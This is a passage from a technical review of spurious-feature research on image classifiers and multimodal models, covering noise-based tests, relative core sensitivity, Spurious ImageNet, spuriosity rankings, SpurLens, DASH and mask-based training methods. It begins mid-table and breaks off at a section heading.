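| Class | Noise on spurious feature, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Noise on core feature, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Noise on core feature, matched total |
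|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

For drakes, the classifier still loses far more accuracy from noise on the water than from an equal amount on the duck. For the bulbul, the two drops become about equal, and for the coucal, jacamar and house finch the order reverses. (The 60.0 may be a misprint, because the paper gives the same figure for the house finch's spurious feature at that $\sigma$.) All 15 classes had a gap of at least 20 points before matching, but only seven do afterwards. If the other 19 of the 34 classes behave similarly, about half of the original count depends on the spurious masks being larger.

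Matching the total noise favours finding reliance on small regions, whereas using equal $\sigma$ favours large ones. Putting the same total into a smaller region requires more noise per pixel, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the coucal's core feature may be hard to make out. The results are safest for classes like the drake and the wok, where both methods agree, and for the sticking plaster, where the two masks let through about the same amount of noise even before matching. For the sticking plaster, the drop was 43.1 points for the spurious feature and 6.2 for the core feature.

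### The revised test

*Core Risk Minimization* lists three faults in the overall comparison. The two accuracies were measured on different photographs, because core accuracy needs a spurious mask and spurious accuracy needs a core mask. The spurious masks were less reliable than the core masks. The two kinds of mask could also overlap, in which case noise meant for the background hit the object too.

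The revised test uses only photographs with at least one core mask and derives both regions from it. It begins by expanding, or dilating, the combined core mask $c$. Each pixel takes the highest value in the 5 by 5 square around it, and the procedure repeats this 15 times, which amounts to taking the highest value within 30 pixels in each direction:

$$\tilde c_{p,q} = \max_{-30 \le u,v \le 30} c_{p+u,\,q+v}.$$

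Spurious accuracy uses noise weighted by $\tilde c$, and core accuracy uses noise weighted by $1 - \tilde c$. Everything outside the dilated core now counts as spurious, even if no one labelled it.

At a pixel on the edge of the duck, the old water mask might be 0.8 and the core mask 0.6. The first test would add noise of strength $0.8\sigma$ there when damaging the water and $0.6\sigma$ when damaging the duck. In the revised test the two strengths always add up to $\sigma$, so if dilation leaves the core value at 0.6, the pixel gets $0.4\sigma$ for the water and $0.6\sigma$ for the duck. Because the mask is soft, some pixels still get noise in both runs, but none can get strong noise in both.

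This changed the main finding. In the first paper, ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy from one kind of noise as from the other. In the revised test, it lost 7.8 points from noise outside the core and 34.6 from noise on the core. Singla and colleagues tested 42 models, and all of them lost more from noise on the core. The claim that ordinary classifiers do not distinguish core from spurious regions therefore doesn't hold under the revised method.

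The new masks are probably the main reason, but the set of classes also changed. The first comparison covered 232 classes, many of them unusually easy or hard, and the second covers 985. Dilation also enlarges the core regions. One that is 64 pixels square grows to 124 pixels square, or from 8 to 31 per cent of the picture, and much of the added area may be water. If the classifier relies on the water next to the duck, the revised test counts that as reliance on the core. Treating everything else as spurious has the opposite effect, because it enlarges the background that receives noise. Separating these effects would require runs that change one thing at a time.

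The revised test also excludes the 15 classes without a core mask. Fatima and colleagues call two of these, snorkel and volleyball, highly spurious because networks still often predicted them when the object was no longer in the image. The averages over the remaining 985 classes therefore leave out some of the worst cases.

### Relative core sensitivity

The plain gap between core and spurious accuracy is a poor way to compare models, because a model that tolerates noise well has a small gap whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues divide the gap by the largest one possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. They call the result relative core sensitivity (RCS), and they adapted it from the study that introduced RIVAL10. Writing $a_C$ for core accuracy, $a_S$ for spurious accuracy and $\bar a$ for their average,

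$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given $\bar a$, since accuracies lie between 0 and 1. If $\bar a$ is above one half, the gap is largest when $a_C = 1$, which makes $a_S = 2\bar a - 1$ and the gap $2(1 - \bar a)$. If $\bar a$ is below one half, the gap is largest when $a_S = 0$, which makes the gap $2\bar a$. RCS runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that noise on the core reduces accuracy more, relative to noise on the spurious region.

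ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.47 per cent and a spurious accuracy of 57.59 per cent, a gap of 26.88 points. The average of the two is 71.03 per cent, which makes the largest possible gap 57.94 points, so the RCS is 0.46. The vision transformer CLIP ViT-B/16 has a core accuracy of 69.32 per cent and a spurious accuracy of 58.92 per cent. Its gap is 10.40 points out of a possible 71.76, so its RCS is 0.14.

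### The comparison of 42 models

In 2022, the convolutional networks had an average RCS of 0.41 and the transformers 0.23. Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features, and suggested that this may be because they lack a built-in bias towards local patterns. CLIP's transformers had the lowest average of all, at 0.13. Training ResNets to withstand adversarial perturbations lowered their average from 0.44 to 0.38. The robust ResNet-50 trained with radius 3, the type of network that made the masks, scored only 0.31, so the masks don't seem to favour the kind of network that made them.

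Accuracy on clean photographs did not predict these results well. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other in clean accuracy but 9.2 points apart in core accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, noise outside core | Drop, noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.6% | 5.1 | 13.0 | 0.18 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 93.1% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
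| ViT-T/16 | 61.1% | 24.3 | 49.3 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 |

Noise outside the core hurt ResNet-50, the only convolutional network in the table, more than it hurt ViT-B/32 or DeiT-S/16. The same was true more widely, with a median drop of 2.3 points for the 14 transformers with ordinary supervised training and 2.7 for the 13 comparable convolutional networks. Noise on the core caused a median drop of 8.1 points for the transformers and 34.0 for the convolutional networks. Transformers score low on RCS because they cope well with noise on the object, not because background noise hurts them more. ViT-T/16 has one of the highest RCS scores in the comparison even though it lost more from background noise than any other model.

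RCS is supposed to correct for general tolerance of noise, but the correction has a flaw. When the average accuracy is above one half, which is the case for nearly all the models, the formula is the same as

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C},$$

where $e_C = 1 - a_C$ and $e_S = 1 - a_S$ are the error rates with noise outside the core and on it. Both rates include mistakes that the model already makes on clean photographs. These cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so they lower the score without saying anything about either region. For DeiT-S/16, the error rate with noise outside the core is 8.6 per cent, and 6.9 per cent was there before any noise.

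*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* adapts the noise test to avoid this problem. It measures how much the model's output for the correct class drops from its value on the clean photograph when noise is added to each region, then divides the non-core drop by the core drop. A value above 1 suggests that the model relies on spurious features. Applying the same ratio to the accuracies above gives 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.27 for DeiT-S/16 and 0.41 for CLIP ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S/16, which were far apart on RCS, are now close. The convolutional networks still do better as a group, with a median of 0.06 against 0.28 for the supervised transformers, and CLIP still does badly. These results give the ranking some support, but not enough to justify saying that transformers rely more on the background.

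The ranking may also depend on the noise level. The 42-model comparison used only $\sigma = 0.25$. On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues used seven levels from about 0.12 to 0.82 and found that transformers' relative sensitivity to the object rose with the noise, while ResNets' sensitivity stayed mostly stable. Transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets at the low levels, and 0.25 is near the low end.

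### Other weaknesses of the test

The test assumes that noise on a region lowers accuracy only if the model uses that region. Accuracy could also drop because the noise disturbs how the network processes other regions. ResNet-50's filters reach across the whole photograph, so noise on the water changes the values it computes over the duck. When Moayeri and colleagues painted backgrounds grey, a new output layer could classify the objects without losing accuracy only if it used the transformers' features. They suggest that changing one region affects how a transformer processes the rest of the image much less than it affects how a ResNet does.

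Interference may therefore explain part of the drop for drakes, but probably not all of it, because noise on the duck itself should disturb the processing of the duck even more, yet it reduced accuracy far less. Interference also can't explain why transformers scored lower than ResNets, because it would make ResNets look more dependent on the background.

Four convolutional networks were more accurate with noise outside the core than on clean photographs. EfficientNet-B4 gained 4.0 points, ResNeXt-50 gained 3.1, ResNet-34 gained 0.4 and Wide ResNet-50 gained 0.3. With 226,946 test photographs, the two larger gains are far too large to be due to chance. The noise may have hidden backgrounds that pointed to a wrong class. If so, a small overall drop in accuracy can hide large effects that partly cancel, with the background helping on some photographs and misleading the network on others. But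 the clean accuracies of these models are also suspicious. EfficientNet-B4 did worse than EfficientNet-B0, and ResNet-34 did worse than ResNet-18, although one would expect the larger network to do better in each case. A problem in how the photographs were prepared for these networks could explain both the gains from noise and the unexpected clean accuracies, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on their scores.

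The test photographs come from ImageNet's training set, and most of the 42 models had already trained on them. Singla and colleagues chose this set because the usual ImageNet test set has only 50 photographs per class, too few to include many examples of each spurious feature. But a network may recognise a photograph it has trained on from almost any detail, so noise may reduce its accuracy less than it would on new photographs.

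Their own training experiment provides a rough check. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's training photographs, leaving out those in the test set, and then ran the same test. Its clean accuracy was 74.4 per cent, compared with 92.2 for the downloaded ResNet-50. Noise outside the core lowered its accuracy by 22.4 points instead of 7.8, and its RCS was 0.62 instead of 0.46. The new network also had a short training run without the usual random cropping, so the downloaded network's earlier training on the test photographs may explain only part of the difference. Still, the gap between these two ResNet-50s is almost as large as the gap between the averages for convolutional networks and transformers.

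This matters most for CLIP, which did not train on ImageNet's labels. Familiar photographs do not raise its clean accuracy on the test set, and the additional errors on clean images lower its RCS through the denominator.

The revised test still doesn't correct for the size of the regions. If the object fills most of the frame, adding noise to the object adds more noise in total than adding it to the background, and the reverse is true if the object is small. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their RIVAL10 analysis with noise of equal total size in both regions and obtained similar results. This supports their comparison between models, but gives less support to comparisons between classes, where object size varies much more.

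Singla and colleagues also ran an analysis without noise. They compared the values of a class's core and spurious units on photographs that the robust ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to that class with the values on correctly classified photographs. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs had higher spurious values and lower core values, which suggests that the spurious features caused the mistakes. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the other 223 showed no such contrast. Low core values are to be expected in photographs that don't contain the object, so the high spurious values are more informative. The analysis applies only to the robust network, but it supports the view that some spurious features lead to errors in unaltered photographs, which noise tests alone can't establish.

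### Later tests

All 42 models date from 2022 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about current classifiers. Later papers have mostly used the scores to judge training methods. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports RCS for a ResNet-18 on about 600 photographs from six classes, and *AttributionScanner* (2024) uses all the accuracy measures to compare retrained networks. Neither paper repeats the comparison between architectures.

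Other kinds of tests suggest the opposite about transformers. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compared transformers with convolutional networks on three datasets, using examples in which the usual correlation does not hold. Transformers did better if they had first trained on a large enough dataset. The noise results partly fit this finding. Moayeri and colleagues found that the original ViT models, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, were relatively more sensitive to the object than DeiT models, which were trained only on the standard version with heavily altered photographs. The amount and kind of training data may therefore matter as much as the architecture.

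The class may matter more than either. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several CLIP models on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Classes that depended strongly on the background with one model generally did so with the others, with exceptions such as a class for which accuracy fell by about 80 per cent with one model and 20 per cent with another. The paper attributes the effect mainly to the dataset and the class. On RIVAL10, too, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object for ships, across models of quite different design.

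## Confirming a spurious feature with real images

Adding noise to the bird feeder in hummingbird photographs shows whether a classifier does worse when the feeder is hard to make out. Neuhaus and colleagues object that every photograph in this test contains a hummingbird, so the test can't show whether the classifier would predict "hummingbird" from a feeder with no bird present. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class.

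A harmful feature can still pass the noise test, because a network that predicts "hummingbird" when it detects either a bird or a feeder will still recognise the bird when the feeder is noisy. Conversely, if a network predicts "drake" only when it detects both a duck and water, noise on the water lowers accuracy even though water alone never makes it predict "drake".

Neuhaus and colleagues also object that the noise test depends on the heatmap being right. Covering the object with a box avoids the heatmap but can hide much of the picture. (They add that noise on core and spurious regions made no significant difference to accuracy. That holds for Singla and Feizi's first comparison but not for the revised one.)

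Their alternative is to find real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. If a classifier labels one of these "hummingbird", it is clearly wrong, and no mask is needed to show it.

### Two kinds of harm

In a spurious class extension, a classifier assigns a class to images that show only the spurious feature. Networks classify bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal these errors.

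A spurious shared feature appears in two classes, and the classifier associates it with the class where it is more common. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but they are more common in ImageNet's training photographs of fireboats. Networks therefore classify many fountains as fireboats. These errors lower test accuracy on "fountain", so an engineer who looked only at accuracy on "fireboat" would miss them.

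A single feature can cause both kinds of harm. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers often appear with both bees and hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that four networks classify as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

### Building Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such photographs in OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million. They had already identified 322 spurious features, each as a neural PCA component whose value can be used to rank photographs by how strongly they show the feature. For each class in a first trial, they examined the 625 highest-ranked photographs that their robust model assigned to that class. Between 77 and 179 of these did not show the object, yet three standard networks also assigned them to the class. The number was lowest for "hummingbird", where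 many of the photographs showed red flowers. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers searched for more on Flickr.

They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, in four steps:

1. They chose 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class.
2. For each feature, they kept the OpenImages photographs that at least two of four networks assigned to the class, and sorted them by the component's value. The networks were the robust ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B.
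3. Two people sorted the top photographs into those that contained the object, those that showed only the spurious feature, and those that showed neither.
4. They kept 75 photographs per feature that both people had placed in the second group.

The resulting 7,500 photographs took at least 15,000 human judgements. That is more work per feature than in Salient ImageNet, which needed only five answers to label each unit. But the question is easier, because people only have to look for a hummingbird in an ordinary photograph rather than interpret a heatmap.

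### The score

A classifier that doesn't depend on feeders should give "hummingbird" a higher probability for photographs of hummingbirds than for photographs of feeders alone. Neuhaus and colleagues measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. If $x$ is a random ImageNet test photograph of class $k$, $s$ is a random Spurious ImageNet photograph for that class, and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives the class, then

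$$\text{AUC}_k = \Pr\big(p_k(x) > p_k(s)\big),$$

with ties counting as half. Suppose three hummingbirds get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two feeders get 0.6 and 0.1. The hummingbird has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random values would score 0.5.

These are some of the averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

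| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |

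Training on more data helped considerably. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to tell a flag from a flagpole. Still, no model with the usual 1,000 classes scored above 0.924, and "flagpole" remained difficult even for models trained only on ImageNet-21k.

Architecture made little difference. When trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B and the standard ResNet-50 scored almost the same, although convolutional networks had done much better than transformers on the noise test. This is another reason not to conclude from the noise test that transformers depend more on backgrounds.

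The robust ResNet-50 did far worse than any standard model. Its AUC on "Band Aid" was 0.246, so in about three out of four pairs it gave the photograph without a plaster a higher "Band Aid" probability than the photograph with one.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still make serious errors, because AUC measures only the order of the probabilities. If a classifier assigns "hummingbird" a probability of 0.9 for every hummingbird and 0.6 for every feeder, the AUC is 1, yet it classifies every feeder as "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found a similar case in a ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets, which had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still classified over 70 per cent of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it classified all 75 photographs as "puck". Reporting the error rate beside the AUC would be sensible.

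The error rate is also imperfect evidence of harm, because a classifier must choose one of its 1,000 classes. If none of them describes a page of handwriting, "quill" may be the most reasonable wrong answer. The bees on the feeder are better evidence because a correct class was available.

### Photographs chosen because they fool a classifier

The selection rule makes all these models look worse than they would on a random sample. Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet had already been misclassified by at least two networks, so the scores don't measure how often a model labels a typical photograph of a feeder "hummingbird".

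The selection rule also affects the ranking, because it favours models that make different mistakes from the four networks used to select the photographs. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, while ConvNeXtV2-B, a later version that wasn't used for selection, scored 0.848. ConvNeXt-L is closely related to ConvNeXt-B, so its score of 0.803 may also be too low. The robust ResNet-50 has the greatest disadvantage, because its components were also used to rank the photographs. Selection can't explain every low score, since ResNet-101 wasn't one of the four and scored only 0.748.

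*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) notes that some photographs in Spurious ImageNet do not fool other classifiers. Some of the "hummingbird" photographs, for example, are classified as "sulphur butterfly". This is to be expected, because a photograph only has to fool two of four networks to be included. The paper trains an image generator on photographs from the dataset to produce new images that fool classifiers more consistently. This avoids searching the web but gives up the dataset's main advantage, which is that its pictures are real.

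Neuhaus and colleagues ran one small check without the selection effect. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, without using any model to filter them. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole". These features are therefore harmful, at least in the robust model. Thirty photographs are too few to estimate the error rates precisely, but repeating the check for all 100 features would take only 1,000 photographs and would be valuable.

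### Sorting the photographs a dataset already has

Spurious ImageNet tests the feature without the object. The opposite test uses the object without the feature, such as an otter on land, and most datasets already contain some photographs like this. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues find them by sorting each class. If $U_c$ is the set of units that workers labelled spurious for class $c$, the spuriosity of a photograph $x$ is

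$$\frac{1}{|U_c|}\sum_{k \in U_c} \frac{F_k(x) - \mu_{k,c}}{\sigma_{k,c}},$$

where $\mu_{k,c}$ and $\sigma_{k,c}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's value over the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a unit with large values from dominating the average. The formula uses a unit's value for the whole photograph, so the exact edges of the masks don't matter.

They sorted ImageNet's 50 test photographs for each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked. They call the difference the spurious gap. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 per cent less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs.

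This test needs no new photographs and no altered ones. Moayeri and colleagues criticise noise tests, including earlier ones by members of their own group, for giving networks pictures unlike any they trained on. The change of method matters most for CLIP. Its transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity in the noise test, but on real photographs CLIP did unusually well when the spurious features were absent. Robust models did unusually badly. (The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its detailed results and the earlier work it cites agree on this order.)

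The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have larger gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how engineers train it.

That is plausible, and it fits the finding that training on ImageNet-21k raises scores on Spurious ImageNet. But the design probably exaggerates the pattern. With accuracy around 80 per cent, the gap between two groups of ten photographs has a standard error of about 18 points. All 89 models saw the same photographs, so if three of the lowest-ranked otters were blurred, every model would show a large gap for "otter". This would increase both the variation between classes and the correlation between models, even if no model used the water. Measuring the same correlation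 after splitting the photographs at random, instead of by spuriosity, would show how much of the 0.69 comes from chance.

In 15.7 per cent of classes the average gap was negative, meaning the models did better without the spurious feature. The largest case was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 per cent lower when the body of the car was prominent. Car bodies are core features of several other classes, so the models predicted a type of car instead. Moayeri and colleagues report that 63.8 per cent of their spurious features are core for some other class. These results resemble the case of the fountain and the fireboat, but many of the predictions may not be mistakes, because "car wheel" is a poor label for a photograph of a whole car. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80 per cent of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from more than one class, compared with 14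 per cent of all ImageNet test photographs.

Photographs at the two ends of a ranking differ in other ways. Otters on land may be closer to the camera, or their whole body may be visible instead of just the head. The noise test avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same photograph.

### Object size and position

Fatima and colleagues used their pictures of pasted objects to control size and position. Each object appears at one of three sizes, on either its own background or one from another photograph. A standard ResNet-50, which classified 76.1 per cent of the original photographs correctly, had these accuracies with the object in the centre:

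| Share of the picture taken up by the object | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |

On the new background, the network lost 29 per cent of its correct answers when the object was largest and 77 per cent when it was smallest. Position mattered less: moving the object to a corner of its own background lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at the largest size and 6.1 at the smallest. A ViT-B pretrained with CLIP showed a similar pattern.

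These pictures are less realistic than the photographs in a spuriosity ranking. The pasted box has visible edges, and a random background may contain evidence for another class. But object size has such a large effect that any comparison of real photographs should account for it. ImageNet has boxes for all its test photographs, so matching the two ends of a ranking by object size would take little extra work.

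### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers written questions about an image. A tester can ask whether the image contains a hummingbird, and the model can answer "no", so it isn't forced to choose a class. But these models have no fixed list of classes, and many have no public weights, so there may be no class weights or units from which to start the search for spurious features.

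Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replace the units with words. For each object, they ask the language model GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with it, then use further questions to remove parts of the object and things that are hard to locate, such as sunlight. The object detector OWLv2, which searches a picture for anything a user names, scores every photograph for each remaining cue. They take the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and ask the model under test three versions of the question "Is there a hummingbird in the image?" They do this for photographs with and without the object, and report the cue that makes the largest difference.

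These are the results for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. The figures are the percentages of "yes" answers:

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

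The table covers both missed objects and false alarms, whereas Spurious ImageNet measures only false alarms and *Spuriosity Rankings* only missed objects. The newest model, Qwen3.5 (February 2026), did no better than the older Qwen2-VL. However, Hosseini and colleagues warn against comparing models this way, and the chosen cue can differ between models. All the open models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

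Reporting only the most influential cue inflates the gaps. If a model recognises 90 per cent of objects whatever the background, the difference between two random groups of 50 photographs has a standard error of 6 points. The largest of ten such differences would average about 9 points by chance, while the reported gaps between the first two columns run from 6.7 to 17.7 points. Hosseini and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline and report that the effects are statistically significant, but this doesn't correct the size of the gaps. Choosing the cue on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would correct it. The false alarm results are more convincing, because the same calculation with a base rate of 1 per cent gives a chance difference of only about 3 points.

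Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because a dataset's labels often leave out objects. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked 137 cases in which a model reported an object that was absent according to the Microsoft COCO labels. The object was there in 25.5 per cent of them, and another 22.6 per cent were ambiguous. Missing labels could bias SpurLens, since an unlabelled keyboard is more likely to be in a photograph with a monitor than in one without. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards and two other COCO classes for this reason.

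The detector seems reliable enough. People agreed with it on about 90 per cent of the ImageNet photographs they checked. Across 20 pairs of object and cue from COCO, gaps based on the detector correlated at 0.988 with gaps based on human labels.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed objects by deleting the parts of the model's input that covered them. On COCO photographs with a strong cue, Qwen2-VL then reported the missing object 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent on real photographs without the object. It also reported objects in 5.5 per cent of trials with a completely black picture. The researchers think unfamiliar input probably explains the high rates. The rates may also be high because a photograph with its object deleted keeps all the usual surroundings, not just one cue. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, tests that erase the object can greatly overstate the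 harm from spurious cues.

They also asked three of the models about photographs in Spurious ImageNet. Qwen2-VL wrongly detected the missing object in 9.5 per cent of them, Llama-3.2 in 11.0 per cent and LLaVA in 12.5 per cent. These rates are far below ConvNeXt-L's 70 per cent or more on "quill", but "quill" was one difficult class, and ConvNeXt-L had no option to answer "none".

SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests. DASH, from the group behind Spurious ImageNet, searches more widely. In one version, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model under test. In the other, an image generator alters its pictures until the model reports the object but OWLv2 doesn't detect it. Both versions then use the results to search ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for similar real pictures that also mislead the model. The generated pictures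 led to stranger discoveries, which a person would be unlikely to predict. One model reported a leopard in photographs of beads, and another reported a dam in cartoons of frogs. But DASH returns groups of pictures without naming the feature they share, so a person still has to work out what misled the model.

DASH found more than 950,000 images for 380 objects and three models. People checked a sample of 3,800 and found that 5.2 per cent contained the object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous, so the automatic filter is fairly good at excluding images that contain the object.

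Augustin and colleagues then tested the images on models not used in the search, which directly measures the selection effect. Every image had fooled the model used to find it. On average, the images fooled one of the new models 60 per cent of the time, Qwen2-VL 18 or 19 per cent depending on its size, and Llama 3.2 11 per cent. Llama 3.2 was about as good as the others at reporting objects that were present, so it wasn't just answering "no" more often.

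DASH-B is a smaller benchmark of images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. It covers 70 objects. GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake on 23.3 per cent of these images, and PaliGemma 2, a small open model, on 59.1 per cent. On POPE, an older benchmark built from COCO, PaliGemma 2 made it only 2.7 per cent of the time. Part of that difference comes from choosing images that two models had already got wrong, so DASH-B is better for comparing new models than for estimating how often they make such mistakes in ordinary use.

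## Using the masks to train or repair a classifier

A core mask shows which part of a photograph the label refers to, so the masks can also be used in training. Singla and colleagues expanded Salient ImageNet mainly for this purpose, because the original dataset was large enough to test a classifier but too small to train a large one.

### Core Risk Minimization

Ordinary training makes the average loss small on the training photographs. Core Risk Minimization (CoRM) makes it small on the same photographs with noise everywhere except the core:

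$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(x + z \odot (1-c),\; y\big) \Big].$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the noise. If a photograph has no core mask, $c$ is 1 everywhere, which removes the noise and leaves ordinary training.

The inner average over all possible noise patterns is intractable, so Singla and colleagues draw one pattern per photograph. Adding noise to every batch made the networks overfit to the noise and lose accuracy on clean photographs. Leaving randomly chosen batches clean, for example half of them, gave a better balance.

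Their second method adds no noise. It penalises the gradient of the loss outside the core:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \big\| (1-c) \odot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y) \big\|^2.$$

The penalty is large when a slight change to the background would noticeably change the loss. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with each method and with both together, four times each:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
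|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37 ± 0.67% | 52.02 ± 1.95% | 12.12 ± 1.75% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74 ± 0.69% | 59.23 ± 6.36% | 11.49 ± 5.67% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06 ± 0.11% | 54.37 ± 1.66% | 12.37 ± 2.39% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95 ± 0.19% | 63.86 ± 2.92% | 8.97 ± 2.95% | 0.759 |

With both methods, noise outside the core lowered the network's accuracy by 11.1 points instead of 22.4. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Clean accuracy rose by 0.58 points and spurious accuracy fell, but both changes are smaller than two standard errors, so four runs aren't enough to establish either.

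The networks trained for only 15 epochs (passes through the data) and without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and altering the training pictures. Singla and colleagues had made the masks for one fixed central crop of each photograph. They point out that one could use random crops by cropping the mask along with the picture, or by running the robust model again on each new crop. They wanted to show that the approach was feasible, and it is not yet known how much of the gain would remain with longer training and augmentation.

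The training masks are also a weak point. Some come from photographs that barely activate the core units, so some masks keep noise off a patch of background and add it to the duck.

The test masks come from the same robust model as the training masks, so both miss the same features. If no unit in that model responds to a duck's tail, training teaches the network not to rely on the tail, and the test counts any remaining use of it as reliance on the background. Human-drawn outlines, such as those in RIVAL10, would give a more independent test.

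The shape of the noise depends on the label, which may cause a subtler problem. A photograph labelled "drake" keeps a clean patch where the drake units respond, while the same photograph labelled "lakeside" would keep a clean patch over the water. The network could learn to use the clean patch as a clue to the label. The core accuracy test places its noise by the same rule, so some of the higher core accuracy could come from this clue. Repeating the test with masks taken from another class's units would show how much of it does.

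### What this training leaves in place

CoRM requires the network to recognise the object when the background is noisy, but not to stop using the background. A network that predicts "hummingbird" for either a bird or a feeder can pass the noise test, and for the same reason it can meet this objective perfectly while still classifying an empty feeder as a hummingbird. If the labels are right, no training photograph labelled "hummingbird" shows a feeder alone.

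The gradient penalty doesn't reliably prevent this either. Suppose a classifier's score $s$ for "drake" is twice the strength of the head plus three times the strength of the water, and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. When both strengths are 1, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The loss is then almost flat, and its gradient with respect to the water is 0.02 in size, even though the water supplies three fifths of the score. Adding a constant of −5 would make the score zero and the gradient 1.5 in size, with the same weights. The penalty squares the gradient, so it is over 5,000 times smaller for the more confident classifier.

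One can avoid this by penalising the gradient of the class scores instead of the loss. RR-ClArC, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender compare, does so for a single feature. It needs examples with and without the feature, from which it estimates a direction $v$ in the network's internal values $a$. It then retrains the network with the penalty

$$\big(\nabla_a [\,m \cdot f(a)\,] \cdot v\big)^2,$$

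where $f(a)$ is the list of class scores and $m$ gives each class a weight. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts it. The method depends on finding the right direction, and a poor estimate could suppress part of the object as well.

### SpuFix

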